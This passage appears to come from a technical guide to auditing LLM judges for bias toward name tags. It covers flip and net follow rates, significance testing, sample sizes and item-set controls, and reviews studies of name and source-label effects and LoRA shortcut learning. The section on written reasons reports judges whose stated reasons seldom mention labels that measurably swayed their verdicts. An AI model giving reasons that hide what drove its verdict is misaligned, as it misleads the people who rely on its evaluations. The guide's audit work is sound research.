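Opposite shifts like these can come from a judge that favours a brand for coding and marks it down for creative writing. Such a judge might rank the vendors correctly on average and still treat individual texts unfairly. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, found that when the name in the filename changed from Sergey to Chen, one judge scored one document 0.24 points higher and another 0.35 lower. The average shift over four documents was only −0.05. For judges that give scores, the two rates correspond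 to the average absolute shift and the average signed shift.

Published papers don't always make clear which rate they report. Marioriyad and colleagues define their "verdict shift rate" as the share of verdicts that change after a swap, but their tables give the difference in how often the judge picked the first response under the two label arrangements, which equals the net follow rate. For labels giving the writer's ethnicity, Gemma-3-27B, one of the judges, scored 0% on a set of factual questions. That could mean that no verdict changed or that ten changed in each direction, though Marioriyad and colleagues take values like this as evidence of neutrality. Tapwal and colleagues' measure of how far labels shift verdicts from the unlabelled version has the same weakness, because it compares totals and not individual pairs.

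The flip rate isn't enough by itself either, because judges sometimes change their verdicts for reasons unrelated to the name, and those changes also count as flips. Random changes tend to split evenly between the two directions, so they raise the flip rate but mostly cancel in the net follow rate. If the flip rate is well above the placebo rate but the net follow rate is near zero, the name may be shifting some verdicts one way and others the opposite way. The auditor can check for this by computing the net follow rate separately for each kind of task.

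A simple rule for ties is to count a move from a win to a tie as half a move in the net follow rate and as a full change in the flip rate.

### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose a judge was trained on labels in which one vendor usually won, and an auditor swaps that vendor's name with a rival's in 200 pairs of answers. After the swap, 38 verdicts switch to the answer that now has the vendor's name, 10 switch away from it, and 152 stay the same. The flip rate is 48/200, or 24%, and the net follow rate is (38 − 10)/200, or 14%.

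McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance. It ignores the 152 unchanged verdicts. If the name made no difference, each of the 48 changed verdicts would be equally likely to go either way, so about 24 should move in each direction. The test statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 27² / 48 = 15.2

The −1 is a continuity correction, which adjusts for comparing whole-number counts with a smooth curve. A statistic of 15.2 gives a p-value of about 0.0001, so an imbalance this large would occur about once in 10,000 tests if the name had no effect. With fewer than about 25 changed verdicts, an exact binomial test is safer.

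The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect. The same 38 and 10 changes among 2,000 pairs would give the same p-value but a net follow rate of only 1.4%. A confidence interval is more informative. Here, the 95% interval for the net rate is about 7.5% to 20.5%.

Next, the auditor swaps two placebo names in the same 200 pairs, and 6% of the verdicts flip. This is the floor, the rate at which verdicts change when the names mean nothing to the judge. The vendor's name produces four times as many flips. If the 12 placebo flips split evenly between the two directions, about six of the 38 verdicts that moved toward the vendor's name and six of the ten that moved away from it are probably noise. The remaining four or so moves away from the name are too few to show that the judge marks the vendor down on some tasks. The auditor shouldn't subtract the 6% from the net follow rate, because random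 flips in opposite directions already cancel out in that rate.

The auditor then runs the same swaps on the untuned judge and finds a net follow rate of 3%, so tuning added 11 points. That increase is less certain than the 14% itself, because both rates have sampling error. If the untuned judge had 14 verdicts move with the name and eight against it, and the two judges' results were independent, the margin of error would be about eight points either way, and the increase could be anywhere from 3 to 19 points. The auditor can reduce this margin by calculating each pair's change from one judge to the other, since the same pairs are often difficult for judges built on the same model.

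### How many pairs and how many repeats

Popov had three judges score four of his own documents under six filenames and planned the number of calls with this formula:

N = kσ²(z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

Here N is the number of calls for each filename, and Δ is the smallest effect worth detecting, 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. The spread of scores, σ, was 0.536 in a pilot run. For a two-sided test at 5% significance, z₁ is 1.96. For 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting an effect of size Δ if it exists, z₂ is 1.28.

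The factor k depends on the comparison. Popov's first hypothesis compared the average for three AI names with the average for two other filenames, so k is 3 × (1/3)² + 2 × (1/2)² = 0.833. The formula then gives about 252 calls per filename, or 63 repetitions on each of the four documents. Comparing one name with one other name takes about 151 repetitions per document, because neither side is an average over several filenames and k rises to 2. Halving Δ quadruples the number of calls needed for either comparison.

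The formula also works for a tag swap with a pairwise judge. The auditor scores each pair as +1 if the verdict moves with the name, −1 if it moves against it and 0 if it doesn't change. The average of these scores is the net follow rate, and their variance is never more than the flip rate, so setting k to 1 and σ² to the flip rate gives a slightly high estimate of the number of pairs needed. Detecting a net follow rate of 14% takes about 130 pairs when 24% of the verdicts flip, and detecting a rate of 5% takes about 630 pairs when 15% flip.

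Marioriyad and colleagues used 100 pairs for each test. With a flip rate of 15%, a sample that size can reliably detect only net rates of about 13% or more. They found net rates of no more than 6% for labels giving the writer's gender and concluded that the judges were effectively insensitive to gender, but the data are also consistent with a modest bias.

### Errors that exaggerate the evidence

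Counting repeated calls as separate pairs, which statisticians call pseudoreplication, is probably the easiest mistake to make. Suppose the auditor in the 200-pair example runs everything five times, gets the same verdicts and enters all 1,000 results. The auditor now has 190 moves with the name and 50 against it, and McNemar's statistic rises from 15 to 80, although no new pairs were tested.

How much a repeat is worth depends on the correlation ρ between repeated judgments of the same item:

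effective number of ratings = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of repeats. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses the same denominator and calls it the design effect. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated ratings were worth between one and two independent ones, and that treating them as ten understated the standard error by a factor of about 2.7. That factor corresponds to a ρ of about 0.7. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of repeats is worth less than one and a half independent ratings.

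Repeats help average out a noisy judge's random changes, but the auditor should average them within each pair and count the pair once. The same problem arises if several pairs share a prompt or a source passage. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends analysing the difference within each item and clustering items that share a passage, which means treating their results as related when calculating the standard error. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for clustering.

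Results from too few documents may not hold for other documents, even when the number of calls is large. The σ in Popov's formula covers only the variation between calls on the same document, but the effect of a name also varies between documents. For the judge in the Chen and Sergey comparison, the shifts on the four documents were −0.11, −0.35, 0.01 and 0.24. The published 95% interval for their average, based on thousands of calls, runs from −0.09 to −0.02. Treating the documents as a sample of four gives an interval from about −0.44 to 0.34. The narrow interval is correct only for those four documents, so the wide one is a better guide to a fifth. Popov's follow-up study used 90 texts written from 30 briefs, with only 12 repetitions of each text and filename, and treated each brief as one observation. An audit should likewise use more texts and fewer repeats of each.

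Testing many names produces false alarms. With 20 names, no real effects and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Holm's correction controls this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that is no longer significant. With 20 names, the p-value of 0.0001 in the worked example would become 0.002 and still be significant, but a smallest p-value of 0.02 would become 0.4 and would not be. Choosing one or two names before the test, based on their training win rates, is better still.

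### Controls built into the item set

Some problems are easier to prevent when building the items than to correct afterwards. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang's *JudgeSense* (2026) is a useful example, partly because they describe their mistakes in detail. Their 880-item benchmark tests whether rewording the instructions changes a judge's verdict. It doesn't test names, but most of its controls would work for a tag swap.

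An earlier version always put the correct answer first in pairwise items, so a judge that always answered "A" scored 100%. The new version includes every pair in both orders, so the same judge scores 50%.

In a name test, position bias can look like tag bias if a script swaps the texts but leaves the names in place. If the vendor's name is always in position A, a judge that always answers "A" will choose whichever text carries that name, and its net follow rate will be 100% even if it never uses the name. If the names are swapped and the texts stay in place, the same judge never changes its choice, and its net follow rate is zero. A zero rate doesn't prove that the judge is unaffected by names, because a strong enough position bias can hide a tag bias. Testing both name arrangements with the texts in both orders reveals the position bias, because the judge's choice of text will reverse whenever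 the texts are swapped.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also found that, in a later draft, the instruction wording perfectly predicted the answer. They had assigned wordings to items in a fixed rotation, and correct and incorrect answers alternated in step with it. Assigning tags in rotation could create the same problem, so the auditor should assign them at random and then check that no simple rule based on tag, position or length predicts the correct answer.

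In JudgeSense's source data for preferences, annotators had chosen the longer response about 70% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues selected items so that the longer response won exactly half the time, and a rule that always picks the longer candidate now scores 50.8%. In their first attempt, they had removed items according to how closely the annotators' votes split, which left one length group with much closer decisions than the other. A judge that was good at close decisions would then have appeared to have a length bias. In a name audit, pairs in which the favoured vendor wrote the better text should be about as difficult as pairs in which the rival did.

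The benchmark also sends each judge the same prompt twice, to measure how often its verdict changes when the input does not. All but one of the 25 judges ran at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness, yet agreement between repeats ranged from 63% to 100% across judges and tasks. An auditor can use the same repeat test to separate the part of a placebo floor caused by ordinary randomness from the part caused by changing the names.

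Subtracting that randomness can make an unstable judge look better than it is, because when a judge often disagrees with itself, rewording has less agreement left to reduce. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through agent software that sent items in batches, its repeat agreement on rating the coherence of summaries fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured effect of rewording fell from 20.6 points to 12.4. They don't interpret results where repeat agreement is below 90%. The judge in the 200-pair example would probably meet that threshold, since even a change of placebo names left 94% of its verdicts the same. The auditor should still measure the floor and the tag swap in the software that will run the judge in production.

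## How judges react to name tags before fine-tuning

Cleaning the training labels won't remove a brand preference that a judge inherited from its base model. An inherited preference can also hide a learned one. For example, if tuning moves a judge's net follow rate for a vendor's name from −10% to 2%, the final rate looks harmless even though tuning added 12 points, and further training on similar labels could add more. An auditor therefore needs to run the judge on the same pairs before it is tuned. On EmoPrefer, untuned judges already leaned towards certain sources without seeing any names.

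In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether LLM judges evaluate answers differently under real model names than under aliases such as "System Star". They called the effect "compassion fade", a psychological term for the decline in empathy as the number of identifiable people grows. A later survey, *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), lists it among the known biases and warns that anonymising model names may shift verdicts. The test prompt in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) puts real names in the answer headings but tells the judge not to favour certain names, so the test measures any bias that remains despite that instruction.

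Replacing aliases with real names changes both candidates' tags at once, so if the verdict changes, either name could be the cause. More recent experiments keep the text fixed and vary the tags more systematically.

### Identical documents under different filenames

Popov asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in his four documents from 0 to 10, with one decimal place and no explanation. The documents were an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, an economics exam answer and part of an unfinished book. He chose texts he considered mediocre so that scores had room to rise. The filename was either "Document" or "Document from" followed by Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each judge scored every combination of document and filename 152 times, for a total of 10,944 calls that cost about $36.

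Filenames that named an LLM raised the average score by 0.12 points for Sonnet and lowered it by 0.09 for Sol and 0.20 for Argon. Popov measured these shifts against the average of the plain filename and one with a human name, "Sergey", which judges may treat differently. His other published comparisons make it possible to separate the two, so the table gives each label's average effect relative to the plain filename alone.

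| Judge | LLM names | Sergey | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.16 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

Sonnet gave the LLM names and Sergey the same bonus, so its apparent preference for LLM names (+0.12) comes entirely from the plain file's lower scores. Sol and Argon scored Sergey higher than the LLM names, by 0.15 and 0.25 points. An auditor who compared Sonnet's scores only with and without a vendor's name could easily mistake a general name bonus for a preference for that vendor.

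The judges did not generally favor their own family either. Compared with the two rival names, the judge's own name lowered scores by 0.04 points for Sol and 0.10 for Sonnet, and raised them by 0.05 for Argon.

Sonnet's label effects on individual documents were much larger than its average effect. It scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under the Claude label than under the rival labels, but scored the book chapter 0.56 lower and the chess overview 0.49 lower. Across all six filenames, the biggest gap on a single document was 0.85 points. By comparison, Sonnet's average scores for the best and worst documents differed by only 1.9 points.

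Part of the explanation may be that Sonnet mostly reuses a few scores. 3.5, 4.5 and 5.8 made up 76% of its replies. The exam answer averaged 3.56 under the plain filename and 4.25 under the Claude filename. Both the averages and the spread around them are consistent with the share of 4.5s rising from about 6% to 75%, with nearly all the other replies being 3.5. If a document is near the boundary between two common scores, a name that slightly changes Sonnet's assessment can change the score a lot, and hardly at all otherwise. This could explain why the effect varies in size, but not why it is sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

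### Persistent and document-specific bias

Four documents are too few to show whether such differences are typical, so Popov ran a second study on generated texts. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote one text for each of 30 briefs, split evenly among academic texts, general essays and reports. The same three judges scored each of the 90 texts under eight filenames, the original six plus "v2" and "from Catherine", in a total of 25,920 calls.

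All three judges now scored LLM names below human names, by 0.11 points for Sol, 0.12 for Sonnet and 0.13 for Argon. The difference was small but very consistent, with LLM names scoring lower in all 30 briefs for Sol and Argon and in 26 for Sonnet.

Only Argon was clearly affected by seeing its own name on its own family's text, scoring such texts 0.16 points higher than under rival names. The writing itself had a larger effect. Under the plain filename, Argon scored text from Google's model 0.55 points higher than expected from the texts' general quality and Argon's strictness. By the same measure, Sol scored its own family's text 0.34 points higher, while Sonnet scored its own family's text 0.28 points lower. Removing the name tags would not remove these differences.

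Popov then split the effect of each label into two parts:

effect of a label on a text = the label's average effect over all texts + the remainder for that text

The average label effect is the persistent bias, and the remainder is the document-specific bias. To compare them, he calculated the share of variance in label effects due to the persistent bias, after correcting for random differences between repeated calls. The brackets give 95% intervals.

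| Judge | Persistent share, 4 human texts | Persistent share, 90 generated texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% (51–95) | 64% (59–70) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19% (10–88) | 18% (13–26) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% (53–92) | 63% (58–69) |

The first study's intervals are too wide for its three estimates to mean much alone, but the second study's estimates were close to all of them. Popov concludes that document-specific bias is often stronger than persistent bias. In the larger study, this was true only of Sonnet, whose document-specific effects were typically about twice as large as its persistent ones. For Sol and Argon, they were about three-quarters as large, still too big to ignore.

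In a tag swap, persistent bias shows up in the net follow rate and document-specific bias mostly in the flip rate. Document-specific bias roughly averages out for a vendor with hundreds of scored outputs, but not for an author who submits one paper.

Part of a judge's reaction to a name tag depends on the document, which is also a reason to test the same texts before and after fine-tuning. Otherwise, a change in the mix of texts could be mistaken for something the judge learned.

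### Expert, human, machine and unknown

Pairwise judges also react to descriptions of a source. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose between the two texts in 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations for lay readers, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. A sentence after the texts attributed each one to a human author, a human expert, an LLM or an unknown source, and a second run swapped the attributions.

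The table gives their verdict shift rates, which are net follow rates, in percentage points.

| Judge and dataset | Human over unknown | Human over LLM | LLM over unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ELI5 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, ELI5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, LitBench | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, LitBench | 6 | 22 | 5 |

GPT-4o also favoured "expert" over "unknown" by 18 points on ELI5. From these results, Marioriyad and colleagues rank the tags, from most to least favoured, as expert, human, LLM, unknown. They inferred the placing of expert above human from one judge on one dataset, because no pair compared the two directly. Gaps of three or four points are well within the noise for 100 pairs, but all 12 shifts in the table have the same sign, which is some evidence of a real effect.

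The most doubtful case is Gemini-2.5-Flash on stories, where no single ranking of the labels fits its choices. It picked the first story 79% of the time when that story was labeled "unknown" and the second "human", but only 53% of the time when the second was labeled "LLM". If "human" helps a story more than "LLM" does, the first story should have done worse against the human label. The shift rates don't show this inconsistency because each one compares a pair of labels only with its own reverse.

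A larger study by Marioriyad and colleagues in 2026 ran the same test on six judges. On the LitBench stories, the human label beat the LLM label by these margins:

| Judge | Human over LLM, in points |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 45 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 16 |
| Llama3-70B | 11 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 7 |

GPT-4o's LitBench figures are identical in the two papers, so they may come from the same runs and shouldn't count as a replication. The new evidence comes from the other judges. All six judges are old models now, but their results go in the same direction as Popov's results on much newer ones.

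Labels that suggest quality more directly had larger effects. On stories, Qwen3-235B favoured "educated" over "uneducated" writers by 74 points, and Claude-3-Haiku favoured texts dated 2025 over texts dated 1950 by 71. A prestigious brand name may work more like "educated" than like "human", though neither study tested brands.

### Whether the written reasons mention the tag

In both studies, the judges were asked to give a short reason with each verdict. In the 2025 study, no reason mentioned a label. In the 2026 study by Marioriyad and colleagues, at most 2% of reasons mentioned the source labels.

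A judge that rarely mentions the label isn't always suspicious, since an honest judge has to mention it only when it affected the verdict. The net follow rate sets a minimum for how often that should happen. If the rate is 45%, at least 45% of verdicts changed when the labels were swapped. In each of those pairs, the label must have decided at least one of the two verdicts, so an honest judge would mention it in at least 22.5% of all its reasons. Gemma-3-27B, with a net follow rate of 45% on stories, mentioned the label in 1.5% of its reasons. For Claude-3-Haiku's preference for recent stories, the minimum is about 35%, and its reasons never mentioned the date. GPT-4o's six-point preference for human answers on ELI5 implies a minimum of only 3%, so the lack of mentions there is weak evidence of dishonesty.

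Mentioning a label doesn't show that it affected the judge's choice. Qwen3-235B referred to the writer's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on ELI5, but its net follow rate for that label was −3%. It mentioned education in 76% of its reasons on ELI5 and 13% on stories.

The reply format is probably one reason the judges didn't mention the labels. They gave their choice before their reason, so the reason couldn't influence the choice. The prompt also asked why the chosen response was better, and "an expert wrote it" is a poor answer. A judge that reasons before it chooses might mention labels more often. In any case, an auditor who finds no brand names in a judge's reasons has learned very little about whether brands influenced its choices.

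### Different labels on two summaries from one model

Tapwal and colleagues labeled one summary as an LLM's and the other as older extraction software's, although the same LLM had written both. Besides asking the judge for a direct verdict, they tried two other prompts, one of which told it to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding.

The other, "proof before preference", has the judge first write notes on each criterion, supported by quotations, without giving a score or verdict. The judge then scores both summaries from 0 to 5 using only those notes, which it can no longer change, and the totals decide the winner. The labels stay in the prompt throughout.

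The first three columns of figures show the label-directed shift, which is the rise in the share of verdicts for the summary labelled "LLM" compared with a run without labels. The last column shows the net follow rate for direct verdicts, calculated from the paper's counts before and after swapping the labels. All figures are in percentage points.

| Judge | Direct verdict | Criteria listed | Proof before preference | Net follow rate, direct verdict |
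|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 51 | 58 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 55 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 45 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 49 | 58 | 0.1 | 0 |

The paper's raw counts give 46 instead of 51 for Gemma's direct verdicts, and 66 instead of 58 for Zephyr with criteria. The discrepancy is more serious for exchanged labels, where the counts show direct verdicts moving towards summary 1 but a second table shows them moving away from it.

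If the counts are right, the judges favoured summary 1 under either arrangement of the labels, so most of the label-directed shift comes from the presence of labels and not from the word "LLM".

Listing criteria in the prompt made the shift larger for every judge. Without labels, this prompt produced ties in 71–84% of pairs, which is sensible because people could rarely tell the summaries apart. With labels, ties fell to 8–22%, and most of the lost ties became wins for summary 1.

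The "proof before preference" prompt nearly eliminated the shift. The judges called 82–94% of pairs ties whatever the labels, and their few remaining choices split almost evenly. The two human annotators behaved similarly. But a judge that calls nearly every pair a tie picks few winners that a label could change. Tapwal and colleagues report no separate test of whether this prompt still resists labels when one summary is moderately better, the case that matters most in practice.

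In another test, judges saw the exchanged labels, gave a verdict, and then learned the original labels. They changed 76–85% of their verdicts with the direct prompt and 5–22% with proof before preference. The test had no control in which judges reconsidered without new information, so some of the changes may come simply from being asked again.

### The same code from different coding agents

An informal experiment that hasn't been peer reviewed used names closer to the brand names in a company's training data. A researcher gave three open models Python code to review and changed only the name of the coding agent that had supposedly submitted it. The models were Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, all with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

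GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 100 functions, each in a correct version and a version with one planted bug, and the analysis used the 63 that passed a further check. For each one, the reviewer had to answer MERGE, which accepts the code, or TEST. In the main version of the prompt, a test took three minutes and merging a bug lost two hours, so a reviewer that minimises expected time lost should merge only if the chance of a bug is below 2.5%. The analysis measured the probability the reviewer assigned to MERGE, which avoids the randomness of sampled answers.

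Without a name, Qwen3.6 gave low merge probabilities, 0.16 for correct code and 0.09 for buggy code. The name "Claude Opus 4.6" raised the average by 0.19. Invented names raised it by 0.08, so only about 0.11 of the increase is specific to Claude. The researcher then translated the instructions but left the code and the name line unchanged.

| Language of instructions | Invented names | Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference |
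|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.08 | +0.19 | 0.11 |
| Polish | −0.02 | +0.03 | 0.05 |
| Chinese | −0.03 | +0.08 | 0.11 |

The effect of having any name was positive or negative depending on the language, but Claude kept an advantage over the invented names in all three languages. Without the invented names as placebos, Claude's advantage with Qwen would have seemed to nearly disappear in Polish.

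In gpt-oss, every family of names lowered the merge probability. The largest drop, 0.20, came from "an external assistant", a label that carries no reputation. Names from OpenAI, the model's own developer, lowered it least, while Google's Gemma names changed 34 of 126 decisions from MERGE to TEST. In English, Qwen3.6 trusted Qwen names less than other names it recognised, so a preference for one's own developer could explain only the gpt-oss result.

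The three reviewers ranked the coding agents differently. Where the correlation between two reviewers' rankings was clearly different from zero, it was negative. The experiment was small and used code from a single generator, and the researcher checked only ten items by hand. Still, it gives a team good reason not to assume that a new base model has the same preferences as its last one.

### Why the effects differ so much in size

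A shift of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale is hard to compare with a shift of 45 percentage points in a win rate. Under JudgeArena's conversion formula, a 0.2-point advantage turns an even contest into a 51.5% chance of winning. But if a judge simply picks the higher score, the same advantage decides every pair whose scores differ by less than 0.2 points. A slight preference can therefore change many verdicts in a pairwise test on close candidates.

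Tapwal and colleagues found that labels shifted judges' verdicts most when the two summaries were worded differently but nearly equal in quality. When judges saw two copies of the same summary under different labels, they called a tie about 98% of the time. When one summary really came from an LLM and the other from extraction software, the LLM's summary won at least 97% of comparisons. If the prompt allows ties, putting the same text under both tags may therefore understate a name's influence instead of showing the worst case. Tapwal and colleagues don't specify which prompt produced the ties, so this needs checking on each judge.

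The position of the tag can change even the direction of the effect. Popov put the filename in the text of the prompt, because the service he used removes the names of uploaded files. In a small additional check with Claude on the exam answer, he compared three ways of delivering the document:

| Delivery | Plain filename | Claude filename | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt, through the original service | 3.56 | 4.25 | +0.69 |
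| Text in the prompt, through Claude's own software | 5.57 | 5.58 | +0.01 |
| Uploaded file, through Claude's own software | 4.77 | 4.49 | −0.28 |

This is one document and one model, but the software around the judge changed the score by more than the filename did.

The content of the label also matters, because real names can bring in a reputation that "another language model" doesn't have. Chae and colleagues found that anonymous "self" and "other" labels moved scores by about 0.4 on a seven-point scale. They also describe an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues that used real names on blog posts. Across three commercial judges, the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them.

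Because results vary this much, a team can't take its baseline from a published study. It has to measure its own judge before fine-tuning, with the prompt in the language it will use in production.

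## How language models fine-tuned with LoRA come to depend on a tag

A baseline shows which names a judge favours before tuning, but not how strongly the training labels will pull it towards a name. To measure that, researchers need to control how well a tag predicts the label. The most thorough experiment of this kind comes from Brown University and used text classifiers, not judges. Mateos Salles and colleagues planted meaningless tokens, such as dates, in training texts that shared a label, then tested how far the tuned models relied on them. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026) added a theory of how rank matters and a set of image experiments.

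The work is mainly about tags that end up in training data by accident. Text scraped from the web often contains leftover HTML or odd formatting. If these are more common under one label, a model can learn to rely on them instead of learning the task. A judge model can come to rely on a vendor's name in its prompt in the same way.

### The experimental design

The main experiments used six models ranging from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, from Snowflake's Arctic, Apple's OpenELM and Meta's Llama 3 families. One further test used a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The four datasets were IMDB film reviews (positive or negative), short financial texts with three labels, CommonSenseQA questions with five answer options, and Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 occupations. The researchers fine-tuned each model with LoRA at ranks 1, 16, 32 and 64.

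They planted tokens only in texts with one chosen label. They varied what share of those texts received tokens, how many tokens each one got, where the tokens were placed, and whether they were dates, country names or HTML tags. In the standard version, each altered text got its own random date, so a model had to learn that any date points to the label. Names such as Amazon and Einstein appear only in a separate test of paraphrasing.

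In most of the published comparisons, half of the chosen label's training texts contain planted tokens. Each of those texts has one planted token in the sparse condition, and in the dense condition the planted tokens amount to 10% of the text's length. Each tuned model is then tested on a clean version of the test set and on a version with tokens planted the same way as in training.

The training loss, the error measure that engineers watch during a run, looked normal throughout, so a team relying on it would have had no warning.

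### What a single token did

In the simplest test, every training review with one particular label contained a single date. The researchers then put a date into all 25,000 test reviews, whatever their label, and counted how often a rank-64 model predicted each label.

| Training data | Predicted negative | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| No planted dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates in negative reviews | 24,686 | 314 |
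| Dates in positive reviews | 512 | 24,488 |

The IMDB test set has 12,500 positive and 12,500 negative reviews. After training with dates in negative reviews, the model therefore called at least 12,186 of the positive reviews negative, and had almost stopped using the text of the reviews.

This is an extreme case, because the date alone determined the label of every training review, and the rest of the text could not improve the model's predictions. Even in the runs that tagged only half of a label's texts, the token never appeared under another label. A vendor's name is rarely that reliable. A vendor that wins 75% or 90% of its comparisons still loses some, and the Brown experiments don't measure how much a model would rely on such a name.

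A pairwise judge also has a slightly harder rule to learn, because noticing the name isn't enough to pick a side. But the base model has usually seen a real brand name many times and may already favour it, so the judge could need less training to learn the shortcut. Mateos Salles and colleagues limit their claims to classification and leave open whether they apply to generated text.

### Why a small accuracy gap doesn't show immunity

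Most of the other results are differences in accuracy between the tagged and the clean test set. The paper calls this difference "accuracy degradation", which is confusing because the model does better on the tagged set, where the token always points to the right answer. The accuracy is balanced, meaning that it averages the share of correct answers over the classes. If there are K classes and a share s of one class has tokens, then

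gap = (s / K) × (R_tagged − R_clean)

R_tagged is the share of those texts that the model classifies correctly with their tokens, and R_clean is the share it classifies correctly without them. IMDB has two classes, and half of one class is tagged, so the gap is a quarter of the difference between R_tagged and R_clean and can't exceed 25 points.

Llama-3-8B could depend heavily on the dates despite a gap of only 0.95 points on IMDB at rank 1 with dense tokens. By the formula, the dates raised its accuracy on the tagged reviews by 3.8 points. If it already gets 96% of those reviews right without the dates, they can add at most four points, even if the model follows them every time. A model that used the dates only in doubtful cases could produce nearly the same gap.

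Only a tag that conflicts with the content can distinguish a model that obeys the tag from one that is only slightly influenced by it. If the researchers added dates to negative reviews, the obedient model would get almost all of them wrong, while the other model would change its answer on only a few. The single-token test included this conflict, but the gap tables for the different models and ranks don't. In an audit of an AI judge, swapping the tags creates it.

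The number of classes also affects how large a gap looks. The next table gives the gaps at rank 64 with dense tokens, with each gap's share of the largest possible gap in brackets.

| Dataset | Classes | Largest possible gap | Arctic-xs (22M) | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | 25.0 | 6.97 (28%) | 1.10 (4%) |
| Financial texts | 3 | 16.7 | 5.89 (35%) | – |
| CommonSenseQA | 5 | 10.0 | 9.96 (100%) | 3.76 (38%) |
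| Bias in Bios | 28 | 1.8 | 0.85 (48%) | 0.64 (36%) |

Llama-3.2-3B's gaps on IMDB and Bias in Bios are each about a point or less. On IMDB the dates raised its accuracy on the tagged texts by 4 points, but on Bias in Bios they raised it by 36. These conversions assume that exactly half of one class in the test set had tokens. The CommonSenseQA results support this assumption, because many runs stop at almost exactly 10 points.

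Size alone did not keep a model from relying on the dates. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had a gap of 12.26 points on IMDB, which means the dates raised its accuracy on the tagged reviews by 49 points.

### What happened at different ranks

The best-known claim in this work is that higher LoRA rank widens the gap when tokens are sparse but narrows it when they are dense. On IMDB with dense tokens, the smallest model's gap fell from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64, and all six models had a smaller gap at rank 64 than at rank 1.

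The results for Arctic-l, a 335-million-parameter model, illustrate both halves of the claim, with one exception. The figures are gaps on IMDB, in points.

| Planted tokens | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| One country name | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| One HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Dates, 10% of length | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |
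| Country names, 10% | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| HTML tags, 10% | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |

The gap grew with rank, as claimed, for a single country name or HTML tag, but it shrank for a single date, which Mateos Salles acknowledges as an outlier. The token's position made almost no difference. At rank 1 with dense dates, the gap was between 11.5 and 11.7 points whether the dates were at the beginning, at the end or in random places.

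The dense half of the claim is also less general than the IMDB results suggest. Across all four datasets, the gap was smaller at rank 64 than at rank 1 in 14 of 21 model-dataset combinations, and larger in the other seven. On Bias in Bios, it was smaller for only one of four models.

CommonSenseQA is the clearest exception. The smallest model stayed close to the 10-point maximum at every rank. It almost never chose the tagged option without a token and almost always chose it with one, so a higher rank could hardly widen the gap and evidently didn't help the model learn the task. OpenELM-3B contradicted the claimed pattern, rising from 4.6 points at rank 1 to 8.8 at rank 64. Llama-3.2-3B followed it, falling from 9.9 to 3.8.

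### The projection account

Mateos Salles explains the reversal with a simplified model of tuning, and says that this isn't a formal proof. The simplified model represents a text x as a vector of numbers, φ(x). The classifier has a weight vector w for each label and picks the label whose weights match φ(x) best. LoRA at rank r can change those weights along only r directions.

Planting a token shifts every text's vector the same way:

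φ(x with token) = φ(x) + αψ

The direction ψ belongs to the token, and α measures how strongly the text is tagged. The account assumes that the weights barely respond to ψ before tuning. This assumption is reasonable for a random date but often false for a brand name, since untuned judges already react to names.

During tuning, two directions compete for the limited space in the LoRA update. One is ψ, and the other, u, stands for the real evidence in the text. How well a direction fits into the update at rank r is the length of its projection P_r, the part of it that lies within the r available directions:

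a_ψ(r) = ‖P_r ψ‖ and a_u(r) = ‖P_r u‖

The token has the same effect on every text, so one direction is enough to capture that effect, and a_ψ hardly grows with rank. Capturing real evidence, such as all the ways a reviewer can praise a film, takes many directions, so a_u keeps growing as rank increases.

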